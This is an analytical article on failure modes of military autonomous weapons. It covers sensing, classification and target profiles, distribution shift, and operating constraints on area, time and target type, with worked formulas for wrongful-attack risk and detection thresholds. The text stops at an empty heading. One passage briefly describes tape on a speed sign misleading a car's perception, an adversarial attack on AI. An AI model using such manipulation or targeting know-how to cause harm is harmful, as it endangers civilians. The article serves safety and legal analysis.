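# Limiting known failures in military autonomous systems, and the failures nobody foresaw

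## Autonomous weapons, their failures and the three ways to limit them

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, essentially defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This includes weapons that operators can watch and override, as long as the weapons need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

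Autonomous weapons are older than modern AI. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), most early ones were defensive, and many were stationary, near their operators, and had fixed limits on the types of target they could engage. But from the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites both the Harpy and a recent case, the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls the V2U autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no radio link to an operator. Other weapons use autonomy only for the "last mile" of an attack, or as a fallback when the link to the operator breaks. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that the concerns about these weapons are mostly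 about reliability, meaning how brittle the targeting is and how often it will be wrong.

Analysis, tests and accidents have revealed some of the ways autonomous weapons go wrong, which engineers call failure modes. Militaries have several ways to limit known failure modes, but far fewer to limit those nobody has yet identified.

### From sensor data to an attack

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. If its operators send it to look for tanks, it gets from raw data to an explosion in four steps.

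1. It senses. A camera, an infrared sensor or a radar turns the surroundings into numbers: brightness, temperature, distance. Dust, smoke and vibration can spoil those numbers before any software has processed them, a problem that Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes* takes from United Nations research.
2. It classifies. Software, often a neural network that has learned from labelled images, gives each detected object a category and a score, such as "tank, 0.87". The category can be wrong even when the readings are right. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* offers the example of an infrared sensor that picks up several radiators standing close together, whose heat the system then interprets as people.
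3. It compares the result with a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the system treats as a target. A profile may be as simple as a band of radar frequencies, or it may combine a category, a minimum score, a range of speeds and a location. The usual trouble at this step is a profile wider than the commander's intention. Russia and Ukraine both field the T-72 tank, so a profile that accepts any T-72 accepts friendly ones.
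4. It engages. The guidance software computes where the target is and steers the munition there. An error in the computed distance can move the aim from the front of a tank to a piece of playground equipment, another of the examples in Popular Science.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes roughly the same work as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which the system must carry out in a wide range of conditions with no human in continuous control. Without that human, an error at one step becomes the input to the next, and a human further along may not catch it either. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as almost empty of civilians. The soldiers who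 act on that rating might not know it was wrong, and in a fast-moving situation they might have no time to check it.

### Failure with no broken part

The Department of Defense directive defines a failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability of the system to perform as intended or designed. Possible causes include malfunctions, coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 version of the directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, counted only force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets. The 2023 version drops that condition,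 so it would now seem to be an unintended engagement if a weapon fired a missile at a friendly aircraft and missed.

Whether an engagement is unintended depends only on what people meant to attack, even if the weapon worked properly. In the T-72 example, the camera works, the classifier is correct, the object fits the profile and the munition hits what it aimed at. The engagement is still unintended because the designers' specification did not cover the situation and so did not match what the commander wanted.

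Self-driving cars have similar perception software and have been used far more in public, so they give some idea of how common such faults may be. Cummings (2026), a study of their lessons for weapons, finds that the largest category of crashes involves possible false detections, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist and is hit from behind. Self-driving cars are rear-ended in 50% of their crashes, compared with around 30% for human drivers. These figures are indirect evidence, since a car can stop abruptly for other reasons. The cause of the false detections is unknown, but may be shadows or low-angle sunlight. A weapon that fired in response to a shadow would have carried out an unintended engagement even though none of its parts had malfunctioned.

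The Department of Defense directive also defines "minimizing" failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job. This expressly does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never attacking. Every measure against a failure mode therefore leaves some risk, and somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable.

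### When the data change

Many failures of this type come from what engineers call distribution shift, a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data its makers used to build and test it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms of this shift. Here, *x* stands for the sensor readings and *y* for the true category of an object.

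In a covariate shift, the distribution of readings *p(x)* changes while the relation between readings and categories, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. Fog and new camera angles do this by producing images of tanks unlike most of those in the classifier's training data. In a label shift, the mix of categories *p(y)* changes while the appearance of each category, *p(x|y)*, stays the same. For example, a weapon that developers tested on scenes full of tanks may be used over a road with one tank among a thousand lorries. In a semantic shift, objects appear that belong to no category in the development data. A classifier with a fixed list of categories will still assign them to one of those categories unless its designers have given it a way to reject them.

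The loss of accuracy can be severe. An Air Force targeting algorithm that was thought to be right 90% of the time was right closer to 25% of the time, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported. Part of the problem is that military training data are scarce. A carmaker can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every side and in all weathers, but few people can photograph a Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missile that way. Developers increasingly add synthetic images generated from real ones, but these cannot be relied on to contain a feature of the battlefield that was missing from both the real images and the developers' assumptions. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes the general pattern as brittleness, in which AI systems can perform extremely well on data like their training set and then falter in new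 environments.

### The "known unknowns" argument

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for UNIDIR, argues that military autonomous systems can perform as their users want only if they collect data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used in their development and testing. War makes all four harder to achieve. Smoke and walls hide things, so the data are incomplete. Enemies plant false data, and even a small change can mislead a system. Researchers got a Tesla in self-driving mode to accelerate to 85 mph by putting a strip of tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign. The surroundings also change from day to day, so the data stop matching those from development and testing. The battlefield will always be more varied than the limited sample on which developers build and check a system.

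Holland Michel concludes that people cannot always expect a system to perform in the field as it did in tests, and that some failures are the "known unknowns" of the title, meaning that users know they will happen but cannot anticipate what they will be.

Given enough weapons in use for enough time, it is hard to dispute that failures will come. The claim that they are "impossible to anticipate" is weaker. It is true of the list of failures as a whole but not of every failure missing from it, because better testing adds to the list all the time. Once someone has described the clustered radiators, for example, testers can test for them. But however long the list grows, the battlefield will vary in ways it does not cover. The Department of Defense's guidebook similarly warns that "black box" components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. In a statement through UNIDIR (2021),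 Holland Michel called autonomous systems "unique" in having failure modes that are wide, inevitable and unforeseeable. The argument does not depend on that claim, which seems too strong, since aircraft and power stations have also failed in ways their engineers did not foresee.

In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which condenses the report and the institute's earlier studies, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) find that technical measures against even known issues may not be fully effective or may introduce risks of their own. For example, adding a backup component makes the whole system more complex, and it can weaken human oversight because operators come to trust the machine and check it less. The researchers recommend that a legal review of a weapon identify the factors that can cause it to fail, compare the environments where developers trained and tested it with those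 where a force plans to use it, and assess whether the people in charge could anticipate a problem or respond to it.

### A person and a tree

In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm and boasted that it could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. Popular Science recounts that the video in the same demonstration marked a person walking in a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. One clip is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the algorithm may have been good at classifying vehicles. But the mistake appeared even in a sales presentation, which tends to show a product at its best.

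A weapon that confuses people with trees may attack trees, which makes it useless, or kill people nobody meant to kill. Once the error is known, soldiers can watch for it, and testers can collect images of trees in different seasons and at different distances and count how often the software gets them wrong. If the error had never appeared in testing, soldiers would have had no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

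What a military knows also affects what the law can require of its members. Spazian and colleagues explain that if tests and reviews gave a military no specific reason to expect a certain data problem, its members would not have to take that problem into account, and no one could reasonably blame them for failing to do so. On its own, this would reward a military for testing little. But all autonomous systems fail, and that may itself be grounds for anticipating harm, even when nobody can tell how or when it will happen. They call this a paradox and do not resolve it.

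### Three kinds of measure

A military that has found the tree error and wants to keep the weapon can restrict its use, adjust its settings or change what it can do.

An operating constraint is a rule that limits which targets a weapon may attack, and in what area, for how long and in what surroundings it may be used. For example, commanders could forbid the weapon's use wherever there are trees and send it only over open desert.

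A tunable parameter is an adjustable setting in the system's decision process, such as a confidence threshold or a speed range. Engineers could require a minimum speed before an object counts as a target, which would exclude stationary objects such as trees.

A functional limit is built into the machine so that it cannot do something, or must stop doing it, regardless of what its decision process outputs. For example, designers of an anti-vehicle weapon could add an interlock that keeps the warhead unarmed unless a magnetic sensor detects a large mass of metal.

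Each measure depends on different conditions. The rule about trees works if the people who launch the weapon know the terrain and obey the rule. The speed setting works if speed distinguishes the objects that matter, but with this setting the weapon will not attack a soldier who stands still. The interlock works if its own sensor does, but it does not protect a person standing next to a lorry.

Real weapons combine these limits, and it isn't always clear where one ends and another begins. Some homing munitions pick up their target only after launch. The Department of Defense still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are within the seeker's view when it switches on, so the classification depends on an operating constraint. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission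 by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision on each attack. Just Security attributes this to both system design and standard operating procedure. How much depends on each matters because a commander under pressure can drop a procedure with one order, while a weapon that has no path from detection to firing without an operator's signal needs new engineering before it can attack alone.

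### The cycle of finding and fixing

Choosing a measure is one step in a cycle. After someone finds a fault through analysis, in a test or after an accident, the military and the manufacturer choose a measure against it. Testers verify that the measure works, within the statistical limits of any test, and that it has not damaged something else. The weapon then goes into service with the measure in place, and its users watch for the next fault.

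In the tree case, one cycle might end with engineers adding the minimum speed. But the setting changes the weapon's behaviour everywhere, not only near trees, so testers have to recheck cases that gave no trouble before. Once opposing soldiers notice that the weapon ignores whatever stands still, they will stand still when they hear it, and the data will shift again because of the fix. Testing therefore has to continue after a military accepts a system, as the Department of Defense guidebook recommends. The directive's conditions for fielding include proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears in use.

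Teams carry out the last step inconsistently. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned 10 officials about 10 military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The sample is small and mixes weapons with tools for surveillance and tactical decisions, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

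## Restricting where, when and against what a system is used

Operating constraints reduce the number of chances a fault has to do harm, without fixing the fault itself. For example, a weapon that mistakes trees for people would still do so if a rule kept it over open desert, but it would encounter very few trees. Commanders can impose a constraint quickly because it doesn't require new code, and it can help even if nobody knows why the fault occurs.

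*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes three types of control that can reduce or compensate for the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. This unpredictability arises because the people who activate the weapon do not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack, which is triggered by input from the surroundings. Controls on the weapon's parameters of use cover the type of target, the area, the duration, the effects of the warhead and fail-safe mechanisms. Controls on the environment keep civilians and other protected people away from the weapon. Controls through human–machine interaction let people supervise the weapon and stop it. Operating constraints mostly belong to the first two types.

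Different people set these restrictions at different times. Designers decide what the weapon can recognise and whether its users can limit where and when it operates. Mission planners choose the targets, area and time for each operation. During the operation, users watch the surroundings and enforce any exclusion zone. Later choices depend on earlier ones, so a commander cannot limit a munition to a half-hour search if its designers gave it no timer.

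The constraints also have a legal purpose. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in 2025, commanders must judge when they activate a weapon whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers the strike and wherever and whenever it occurs. The ICRC thinks they can do this only if strict constraints limit the number of possible outcomes.

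### Type of target

Limiting the types of target a system can attack addresses target profiles that cover more than the commander intends to attack. Such a limit works best if the law treats everything that fits the profile the same way. Whether it does depends on why an object is a lawful target.

*Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) explains that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) allows attacks on an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage at the time. Some objects qualify by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military headquarters. Others qualify by location (a mountain pass), by purpose (a building the enemy evidently intends to use) or by use (a pick-up truck from which soldiers are firing).

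The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, whose status doesn't change during a mission. A pick-up may be a lawful target in the morning and a farmer's transport in the afternoon. Sensors measure shape, heat, sound and movement, which reveal much about what an object is but little about how someone is using it. According to the ICRC, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine, but a weapon that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

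That restriction would not prevent some known failures. Friendly and enemy T-72s are both military by nature, so the limit on target type relies on intelligence about everyone's equipment, including that of the user's own side. A wrecked tank may also keep its shape after it has stopped mattering to the battle. *Increasing complexity*, a report by Kayser and Pletsch (2023) for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, mentions civilians looking for scrap metal on a destroyed tank as one situation that could confuse target recognition.

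Designers limit what a weapon can attack by choosing which target signatures go into its library, and planners can narrow that set for each mission. This narrowing matters more than it used to because earlier systems often had a single target type, such as incoming projectiles, whereas newer ones can hold a database of many. Kayser and Pletsch warn that users who leave the whole database active may be unable to predict what the weapon will attack. Planners can also put schools, hospitals and other protected places on a no-strike list, but its accuracy depends on the map used to create it.

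### Area and duration

An area limit reduces the number of unexpected objects the weapon meets and lets planners inspect the remaining ground more closely. A time limit leaves less time for the situation to change after the weapon's users have assessed it. Planners may fix the weapon in place, program a boundary that software enforces, or switch the weapon on and off remotely. They need to know what is in the area at the start and what is likely to enter it.

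A simple calculation shows how much these limits can achieve. Suppose a loitering munition is looking for tanks over farmland, where its software sometimes takes a tractor or a lorry for a tank. Let *A* be the search area in square kilometres and *T* the search time in hours. At the start there are *ρ* tank-like objects per square kilometre, and *b* more arrive per square kilometre per hour. The munition therefore examines *ρA* objects that were there already and *bAT* that arrive during the search. If it attacks each with probability *p*, then

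Expected wrongful attacks = (*ρA* + *bAT*) × *p*

The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe a real weapon. The rows use *ρ* = 0.5, *b* = 0.15 and *p* = 0.01, except the last, where a busy road raises *ρ* to 5.

| Mission | Tank-like objects examined | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km² for 3 hours | 20 + 18 = 38 | 0.38 |
| 40 km² for half an hour | 20 + 3 = 23 | 0.23 |
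| 10 km² for 3 hours | 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 | 0.10 |
| 10 km² for half an hour | 5 + 0.75 = 5.75 | 0.06 |
| 10 km² for half an hour, over a busy road | 50 + 0.75 = 50.75 | 0.51 |

Tightening both limits reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks per 100 missions from about 38 to about 6, a factor of 6.6 that does not depend on *p*. If testers were badly wrong and the true value of *p* was 0.05, the expected numbers would be about 190 and 29, which is the same proportional reduction. The remaining risk may therefore be much higher than anyone believes, but limiting exposure still reduces the risk by the same factor, as long as *p* is about the same in the small area as in the large one.

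The benefit disappears if the smaller area is in the wrong place. Over a busy road, the short search of 10 km² has a higher expected number of wrongful attacks than the long search of 40 km² over farmland. The table understates the risk over the road because it leaves the arrival rate unchanged, and new vehicles would arrive there much faster. A rule that limits only the size of the area, to 10 km², could therefore make things worse.

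A smaller area reduces both the number of objects already there and the number that arrive during the search, but a shorter time reduces only the arrivals. Even an instantaneous search of the full 40 km² would examine the 20 objects already there, for 0.20 expected wrongful attacks. Time limits are most useful where traffic is heavy, or where planners have just checked the ground and know it is nearly empty.

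These limits also mean that the munition finds fewer real tanks. If the planners have no idea where in the 40 km² the tanks are, searching a quarter of the area gives them at best about a quarter of the chance of finding one. They could search the whole area in four half-hour missions of 10 km² each, checking each part again before launch, for a total of 0.23 expected wrongful attacks instead of 0.38. But a force can get the larger reduction, to 0.06, without losing much of its chance of finding targets only if it already has a good idea of where they are.

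### Number of attacks

The formula gives an average, which can hide how errors cluster. A classifier that mistakes one model of tractor for a tank will probably do so again the next time that model appears. If the weapon can strike repeatedly, most missions might go well while a few go terribly.

Limiting the number of attacks addresses this repetition. The ICRC recommends limiting the number of strikes in an operation, as well as its area and duration, to reduce the risk that civilians are within the effects of a strike or that the commander's assessment is out of date. Planners set the number from an estimate of how many real targets are present. If reconnaissance has found three tanks, there is little reason to allow ten strikes. For a munition that destroys itself on impact, the limit is the number launched, while designers can build a cap into a reusable weapon.

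A cap on the number of strikes limits the total damage but does not improve the choice of targets. A weapon limited to one strike could still use it on a tractor. But the cap lets users examine the result before they authorise another attack.

### Absence of civilians

Keeping the weapon away from civilians addresses two dangers. The weapon may mistake a civilian object for a target, or it may correctly hit a tank while civilians are standing next to it. The formula covers only the first danger.

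Commanders can choose an area with no civilians or try to keep civilians out of one. At sea and in the air, they can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft to stay out. On land, they can use barriers, signs and voice warnings. All of this requires current information about where civilians are and where they are going, and enough control of the area to enforce the restrictions. Boulanin and colleagues note that the enemy may interfere with such measures, and that it is hard to exclude civilians well enough in populated areas.

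Landmines are a discouraging precedent for such restrictions. They are crude autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise, so armies marked minefields with signs and landmarks and fenced them off. These measures were ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians, and in 1997 the Ottawa Treaty prohibited anti-personnel mines. One likely reason the measures failed is that a mine can outlast its fence and the people who knew why the fence was there. Warning people is much easier for a ship, which has to broadcast only during the hours when its air defences are active.

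### Constraints on weapons in service

With the large exception of mines, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or kept out, according to the ICRC. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time.

Close-in defences such as Goalkeeper and Phalanx, which fire at incoming projectiles, combine several constraints. Kayser and Pletsch give three reasons why these weapons have raised fewer concerns than newer ones. Their fixed position limits the area in which they can apply force. Their users are in the same place as the weapon, so they can notice changes and switch it off. The target profile is also simple, and few civilian objects resemble a projectile flying towards a ship. Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles, has an even narrower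 profile because it fires only if its computer calculates that the incoming munition would hit the vehicle.

C-RAM, which defends military bases against rockets, artillery and mortars, has an area limit that changes during use. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, describes how operators constantly update its computer with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which the computer uses to work out the zones where the system may fire. C-RAM is active only for limited periods, and its rounds destroy themselves if they miss. A speaker at the meeting said that nobody had reported collateral damage in the previous 11 years. This record is encouraging, but it covers only reported incidents, and it cannot show how much is due to the zones and how much to the operators, who can stop the system at any time.

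Even simple profiles do not remove every known failure. Another speaker put the success rate of Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, at almost 90%, but said it had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats.

Loitering munitions are harder to constrain because they search for targets. Users set the area and duration of the search, but physical limits on flight time and range help only with the smaller models. The Hunter 2-S from the United Arab Emirates flies for 30 minutes and up to 10 km. Iran's Shahed-136 has a range of 2,500 km, which does little to restrict where it can attack. A human still seems to approve each attack by most loitering munitions, but Kayser and Pletsch point out that removing this step would be technically easy.

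Some weapons require users to set these limits for every mission, while others offer a few preset modes. Setting the limits each time takes longer, but it makes users think about where they are about to use the weapon. A preset mode may carry over assumptions from another place, such as that the roads are empty.

### How constraints fail

A constraint can fail while the weapon obeys it perfectly, because the world has changed since somebody chose it.

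In the simplest case, civilians arrive after launch. In one scenario in Bruun, the target area is around a highway connecting two enemy military sites. Civilians normally use the highway, but surveillance drones have detected none since the war began, so a planner might reasonably assume that hardly any will arrive. Suppose the residents of a nearby town then leave, and cars that resemble targets enter the area at 10 per square kilometre per hour. The half-hour search of 10 km² in the earlier example would then examine 55 objects instead of about 6, raising the expected number of wrongful attacks from 0.06 to 0.55. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, nobody can recall the munition.

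An object's use can also change. The ICRC cites a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while that use lasts, and its appearance may not change when the use ends. Objects that are military by nature pose less of this problem, but the people in and around them can still surrender. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that weapons that operate for long periods need narrower target profiles, smaller areas of operation and stronger control over the environment to make up for the added time.

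Finally, commanders may widen the limits, because every constraint puts some targets out of reach. A commander who is losing ground will notice the missed tanks more than the accidents the limits prevented. Small extensions add up quickly. Doubling both the area and the time of the short farmland mission raises the expected number of wrongful attacks from 0.06 to 0.13, since the number of arrivals quadruples.

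The ICRC reports a recent trend towards loosening the constraints on where, and against what, militaries may use autonomous weapons, and it lists loitering munitions among the examples. This is evidence about the general direction of practice, not about what particular commanders do in battle. Jamming is one source of pressure to loosen the constraints. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Kayser and Pletsch cite, considers it the main reason Russia and Ukraine have been putting more AI into their weapons. When jamming cuts a weapon off from its human supervisor, Boulanin and colleagues would tighten the limits on targets and rely more on fail-safe mechanisms. But a force that turns to autonomy because its remote-controlled weapons no longer work will be tempted to give the autonomous ones the same wide range of jobs.

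### Where the limits proved hard to specify

In January 2024, SIPRI asked 22 experts in Stockholm, including military lawyers and government policy advisers, which limits they would put on two hypothetical loitering munitions. Bruun reports the results. Most participants specialized in international humanitarian law, so the exercise is better evidence about legal disagreements than about ethical or technical ones.

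The first munition, Alpha-100, searches for armoured vehicles over 20 km² for up to two hours, in places where jamming may prevent contact with it. Most participants tolerated its use against tanks in an unpopulated combat zone, but they disagreed about whether "military by nature" was a narrow enough limit. Some would have allowed attacks only on objects that were also large, stationary and of significant military value, and a few objected to attacking tanks with people inside.

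A later version, the one proposed for the highway, also looks for pick-up trucks with mounted turrets. Everybody wanted much stricter controls. More than half thought nobody should design or use an autonomous weapon to attack objects that become targets only because of how they are used, because the risk of error was too high. The others preferred to decide case by case, depending on the location, the value of the target and the alternatives to an autonomous weapon.

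The participants also disagreed about whether to rule out all areas where civilians may be present. Some would have accepted such areas only with real-time supervision. Others thought that a smaller area and a shorter search could compensate, or that a very valuable target could justify more risk. The second munition, designed to attack soldiers in trenches, divided the group equally, even when it would search for only 20 minutes. One side argued that it might kill soldiers who were wounded or surrendering, and the other argued that strict limits on area and time could make its use lawful.

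Participants agreed more about combinations of factors. The scenarios varied how predictable the target, the surroundings and the weapon's software were, and most participants found the use problematic or impermissible once more than one of these was unpredictable. This seems sensible given the formula, which multiplies the number of objects examined by the chance of attacking each one. An empty desert can make up for a mediocre classifier, and an excellent classifier can make up for some traffic, but nothing makes up for a mediocre classifier over a busy road. The participants also agreed that users need extensive knowledge of the surroundings, including civilian movements beyond the target area, where new arrivals come from.

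Participants did not agree on how accurate a weapon must be. Alpha-100 recognised targets with 85% accuracy in clear, uncluttered conditions and 65% in cluttered ones. Many participants rejected 85% in any circumstances. Others would have accepted it if a failure meant only that the munition hit the ground. Their condition matters because an accuracy rate alone does not give the value of *p*. A munition that fails to recognise 15% of tanks and one that attacks 15% of tractors could both be called 85% accurate, although only the second endangers farmers.

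## Tuning detection thresholds and target criteria

Users can often make a munition attack fewer tractors but overlook more tanks, or the reverse, by changing its tunable parameters. This may take only minutes and does not require rebuilding anything. Some of these parameters are criteria that engineers write by hand, and others are thresholds on the score that a trained classifier gives each object.

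### Hand-written criteria

According to Cummings, the vast majority of the AI now in weapons follows rules that people wrote, not patterns that a neural network learned from data. In air defence, for example, a radar measures an object's speed, altitude and heading, and software compares each value with a set range. A ship's crew that expects sea-skimming missiles might set a speed between 200 and 1,000 metres per second, an altitude below 100 metres and a heading within 10 degrees of the ship (the numbers are illustrative). An airliner at 250 metres per second meets the speed criterion but flies far too high. A helicopter coming in to land is low and on the right heading but much too slow.

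Requiring an object to pass several tests removes most false matches, but less reliably than it would if the tests were independent. Suppose there are three tests, and each passes 95% of missiles and 10% of other objects. If they were independent, together they would pass about 86% of missiles and only 0.1% of other objects. But a friendly jet that comes home low and fast passes all three, and will do so every time it flies that way. In 2003, the broad criteria of Patriot, an American air-defence system, matched a British jet in this way.

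Tuning means moving the edges of the ranges. If engineers raise the altitude limit to 3,000 metres to include missiles that dive on the ship, they also include aircraft on approach to a coastal airport. If they lower it to 30 metres, the system may still miss a missile flying at 20 metres, because radar measures the height of low, distant objects poorly and could give a reading of 40 metres.

The main advantage of such rules is that people can read them, although this also helps an enemy who learns them. An officer who sees a limit of 3,000 metres can compare it with a chart of air routes and object before anyone switches the system on. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) contrasts older weapons such as the Harpy, whose simple tracking functions make it predictable, with weapons that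 use modern machine learning, whose reasons for a decision may be impossible to audit.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

A classifier combines many features of an object into one score, and the weapon attacks if the score exceeds a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that score above the threshold. This was *p* in the formula for expected wrongful attacks over farmland. The miss rate is the share of real targets that score below the threshold.

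Neither rate tells a commander what share of the weapon's attacks will hit real targets. That also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects the weapon examines. If *π* is the base rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *m* the miss rate, then

Share of attacks that are correct = *π*(1 − *m*) / [*π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)*f*]

Suppose the scores of non-targets follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the scores of targets follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The distributions overlap, so no threshold separates targets from non-targets completely. With the threshold at 2, the weapon attacks 2.3% of non-targets and half of all targets. The table shows what happens when it examines 10,000 objects.

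| Base rate and conditions | Threshold | Targets attacked | Non-targets attacked | Share of attacks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 2 | 500 of 1,000 | 205 of 9,000 | 71% |
| One in a hundred | 2 | 50 of 100 | 225 of 9,900 | 18% |
| One in a hundred | 3 | 16 of 100 | 13 of 9,900 | 54% |
| One in a hundred, non-target scores 1 higher | 3 | 16 of 100 | 225 of 9,900 | 7% |

The weapon and its error rate are the same in the first and second rows, but in the second it encounters far more objects that it could misidentify. If testers put equal numbers of targets and non-targets on a range, they would find 96% of attacks correct at the same threshold. That figure would be nearly useless for predicting the weapon's performance on a road with one tank among a hundred vehicles.

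Raising the threshold to 3 cuts the false alarm rate to 0.13%, so slightly more than half of the attacks are correct again, but the weapon misses 84% of targets. In the last row, a change in the weather adds 1 to the score of every non-target, perhaps because the sun has heated metal roofs until they resemble engines. The false alarm rate returns to 2.3%, which makes wrongful attacks as frequent as they were at the looser threshold, and the weapon still misses 84% of targets.

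### A rule for setting the threshold

Statistical decision theory gives a rule for choosing the threshold. Let *C*<sub>F</sub> be the cost of a false alarm (a wrongful attack) and *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If an object has probability *q* of being a target, attacking it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*C*<sub>F</sub>, because the attack is wrong with probability 1 − *q*. Holding fire has an expected cost of *qC*<sub>M</sub>. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

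*q* / (1 − *q*) > *C*<sub>F</sub> / *C*<sub>M</sub>

The left side is the odds that the object is a target. Bayes' theorem splits these odds into what was likely before the weapon examined the object and what the score adds:

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *L*(*s*) × *π* / (1 − *π*)

Here *L*(*s*) is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often targets receive the score *s* than non-targets do. Substituting and rearranging gives the rule. Attack only if

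*L*(*s*) > (*C*<sub>F</sub> / *C*<sub>M</sub>) × (1 − *π*) / *π*

In the example, *L*(*s*) = e^(2*s* − 2), so a score of 2 is about 7 times as common among targets as among other objects, and a score of 3 is about 55 times as common. If both errors are equally bad and one object in ten is a target, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 9, which puts the threshold at 2.1. If one in a hundred is a target, the ratio has to exceed 99 and the threshold rises to 3.3.

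If a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a miss and one object in a hundred is a target, the threshold rises to about 4.4, and the weapon misses more than 99% of targets and hardly ever attacks. That may well be the right result for such a weak classifier where targets are so rare, because tuning the threshold cannot make the scores any better at distinguishing targets from other objects.

### Who chooses the costs

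Engineers can measure the likelihood ratio in tests, and intelligence officers can estimate the base rate, but nobody can measure *C*<sub>F</sub> / *C*<sub>M</sub>, the number of missed targets that someone would accept to avoid one wrongful attack. Choosing that number means weighing a farmer's life against the harm that a surviving tank might do, and skill in statistics does not help with that.

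The right threshold also depends on the mission. If a ship's crew fails to detect an incoming missile, they may die within seconds, whereas a force whose loitering munition fails to detect a tank has usually lost only an opportunity, and may get another. A self-driving car that brakes for a shadow usually does less harm than one that fails to brake for a pedestrian, so its makers have reason to accept many false alarms. Missed detections account for only 10% of the crashes that Cummings analysed, a far smaller share than possible false detections. This is consistent with makers tuning the cars to brake when in doubt, although crash data alone cannot show that they did. For most weapons, a false alarm does more harm than a miss, so a threshold copied from a driving system would be dangerous.

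The law does not set the number either. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at the US Military Academy, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that an attacker needs reasonable grounds to believe that an object or person is a lawful target, and that many factors bear on whether such grounds exist. This standard should at least rule out some uses of the formula. If commanders considered a miss ten times as bad as a wrongful attack, applying the formula would mean attacking anything with more than a 9% chance of being a target, which seems too low to count as reasonable grounds.

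Governments, through their policies and rules of engagement, and commanders, within those rules, are supposed to decide how to weigh mistaken attacks against missed targets. But an engineer may make that decision without noticing. Many classifiers express their scores as probabilities, and 0.5 is a common default threshold. If the probabilities are accurate, an engineer who keeps that default is treating killing a farmer and missing a tank as equally bad.

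Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful attack, even if nobody made that judgment deliberately, and anyone who knows the base rate can work it out. In the example, a threshold of 2 makes sense if one object in ten is a target and the two errors are about equally bad. A force that keeps the same threshold where one object in a hundred is a target is acting as if a miss were 13 times as bad as a wrongful attack. Commanders might well reject that ratio if they saw it, but they have no reason to ask about it when the settings screen shows only a threshold of "2".

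### What a confidence score means

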